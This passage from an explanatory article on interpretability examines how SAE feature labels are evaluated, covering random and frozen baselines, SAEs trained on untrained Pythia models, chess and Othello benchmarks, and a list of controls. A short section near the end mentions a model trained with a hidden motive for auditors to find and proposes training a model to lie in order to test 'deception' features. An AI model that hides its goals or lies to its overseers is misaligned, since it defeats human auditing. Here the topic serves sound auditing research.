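The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If *u* is the starting direction and *v* is a true feature perpendicular to it, the decoder direction can become

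d = 0.8u + 0.6v

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any decoder direction is practically zero. But that calculation requires a cosine of 0.8 with the true feature, and a direction can learn a great deal without getting that close.

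The stricter version, with a minimum cosine of 0.95, is stronger evidence because it lets a direction turn by only 18 degrees and still scored 0.68 on editing. The fully frozen SAEs did worse, at 0.55 and 0.64. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 by definition, so 0.55 is a poor result. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so similar scores there mean little.

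Across all the statistical comparisons, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 20 of 30 on editing and 21 of 30 on probing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group matched the trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Freezing the decoder is also a weak control for autointerp, which depends only on when a feature activates. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each feature kept its activations but had another feature's direction. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and about the same number of active features:

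| SAE | Autointerp | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Entirely random | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling left the autointerp score unchanged but sharply lowered the editing score, so an autointerp score is no evidence for the output claim. The random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on both tests, though 0.694 is a high score for untrained features.

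The frozen encoder is a better control for autointerp, because what activates its features is mostly random. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. If 0.7 were the pass mark and 90% of good labels reached it, a pass would raise a 50% belief that a label is good to 75%, as in the first example. We would expect some random features to pass, since people also found patterns in random directions in BERT.

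### SAEs on untrained language models

A different control is to randomise the subject model but let the SAE learn normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained SAEs on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In one set of copies they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, and in another they randomised those too.

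They also needed a control in which a label should have nothing to describe, so they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared. This meant the model received no information about the text.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

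A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the autointerp pipeline partly explained it. Chen's work on marked tokens shows how a pipeline can inflate scores, but if the scorer had only been counting marks, the control would probably have scored well too.

The paper originally had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The latest version makes a narrower claim about the metrics, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. They found one such difference by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

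H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here *pₜ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top-activating examples. *H* is 0 if a feature activates on only one token, and 3 if it activates equally on eight (with logarithms to base 2). In the trained models, *H* rose from layer to layer, which suggests that features in later layers depend less on particular words. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise. But the control had the highest values, so a high *H* doesn't prove that a feature is abstract.

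### A label can be true of a random feature

If a feature in an untrained network activates only on the token "coffee", then "the word 'coffee'" is a correct label for it. The label rightly gets a high score, because a scorer can use it to predict the activations well.

Heap and colleagues consider this possibility themselves. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, and an SAE may describe that information accurately. They illustrate this with a simplified layer. Let *z* be a list of features, nearly all of them zero, and let the columns of *D* be their directions, so that the input is *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights *W* gives

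Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active as before, but with new directions. An SAE could find them again although the layer has learned nothing.

Which labels count as bad in the formula for *b* therefore depends on the claim being tested. A claim that the label describes when the feature activates should be tested against labels from other features. Autointerp does reasonably well on this test, since Paulo and colleagues found that real labels scored well above random ones. A claim that the model learned the concept during training has to be tested by comparison with an untrained model, and fuzzing can do badly on that test.

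Neither comparison shows that the model uses the feature. An untrained network predicts text very badly, so its "coffee" feature can have a perfect label without contributing to any skill. The same can be true in a trained model, so showing that the model uses the feature still requires an ablation or an interchange intervention.

A well-labelled feature may not reappear when someone trains the SAE again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, two such SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. In Pythia 160M, one feature's label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 on detection, but the feature's closest counterpart in a second SAE was unrelated. Features that reappeared in more SAEs tended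 to have better scores. An older SAE design was also more consistent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Even the similarity between two SAEs needs to be compared with the similarity expected from random directions. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, when computing power is limited, an SAE's reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while its directions are hardly more similar to a second SAE's than random directions would be.

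### Board games with a known position

A program can work out the exact state of a board game after every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models trained on lists of moves from chess and Othello. The models are given only the moves, but earlier studies had recovered the state of the board from their activations. For chess, the paper defines 768 properties, one for each type of piece on each square, such as "there is a knight on f3".

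They measured coverage by finding the feature with the best F1 for each property and averaging these scores. To reconstruct the whole board, they used 1,000 games to find features that indicated a property with at least 95% precision, then used those features to predict the positions in another 1,000 games. Neither test used a language model to write or judge explanations. The table gives coverage first and reconstruction second.

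| Method | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

This test separates trained from random models far better than autointerp did. A likely reason is that the concept isn't visible in any single token. A network can detect the word "coffee" from the token alone, but it has to keep track of the moves to detect that a knight is still on f3. The probe also found the information about single squares in the models, so the SAEs' lower coverage is a failure of the SAEs, not the models.

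A different benchmark, *FIND* (2023), tests an automated explainer on functions whose structure is known in advance. The explainer chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description, which the benchmark compares with the known structure. The language models of the time were not reliable enough at this. Today's models may do much better, but the design is still useful because it can catch a fluent description that is wrong.

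### From chess squares to deception

Success on a board game is limited evidence about abstract features in a large model. A program can check whether a knight is on f3, but people disagree about what counts as deception. Karvonen and colleagues also note that they chose the properties themselves and that finding comparable measures for natural language remains hard. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models, so an SAE faces a different problem in each.

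Synthetic data have a similar limit, because a design that succeeds on them may not succeed on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their synthetic benchmark a lower bound. It assumes that every activation is a sum of feature directions, which is what SAEs are designed for, so a design that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a real model. They also argue that their results carry over, because several known patterns from real models reappear in their data, such as Matryoshka SAEs having better features despite poorer reconstruction. But TopK's large lead over other designs on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data didn't carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions came about as close to the trained one as those of other designs did.

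Training a known behaviour into a language model is closer to the real problem. Anthropic did this when it gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive for auditors to find. Researchers could test a "deception" label by training a model to lie under conditions they control, then checking whether the feature activates on those lies. But these lies may look different inside the model from lies it learned to tell by itself.

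### Controls to run for any label

1. Score the feature with labels from other features, and with a rule that ignores the label.
2. Run the same test on an SAE with random weights, adjusted so that about as many features are active. This needs no training.
3. To claim that the model learned the concept, repeat the test on an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model.
4. Check whether a single token accounts for most of the feature's activation. If so, the label should name that token.
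5. For a test of the output claim, shuffle the decoder directions. If the score doesn't fall, the test isn't measuring the output.
6. Train a second SAE from different starting weights and look for the feature there.
7. Include features with well-established meanings, such as Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script. If they fail, the test may be too strict.
8. Report the pass rates of the known and random features, and how many of each were tested. If 30 of 100 random features pass, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the 75% in the first example could be anywhere from 70% to 81%.
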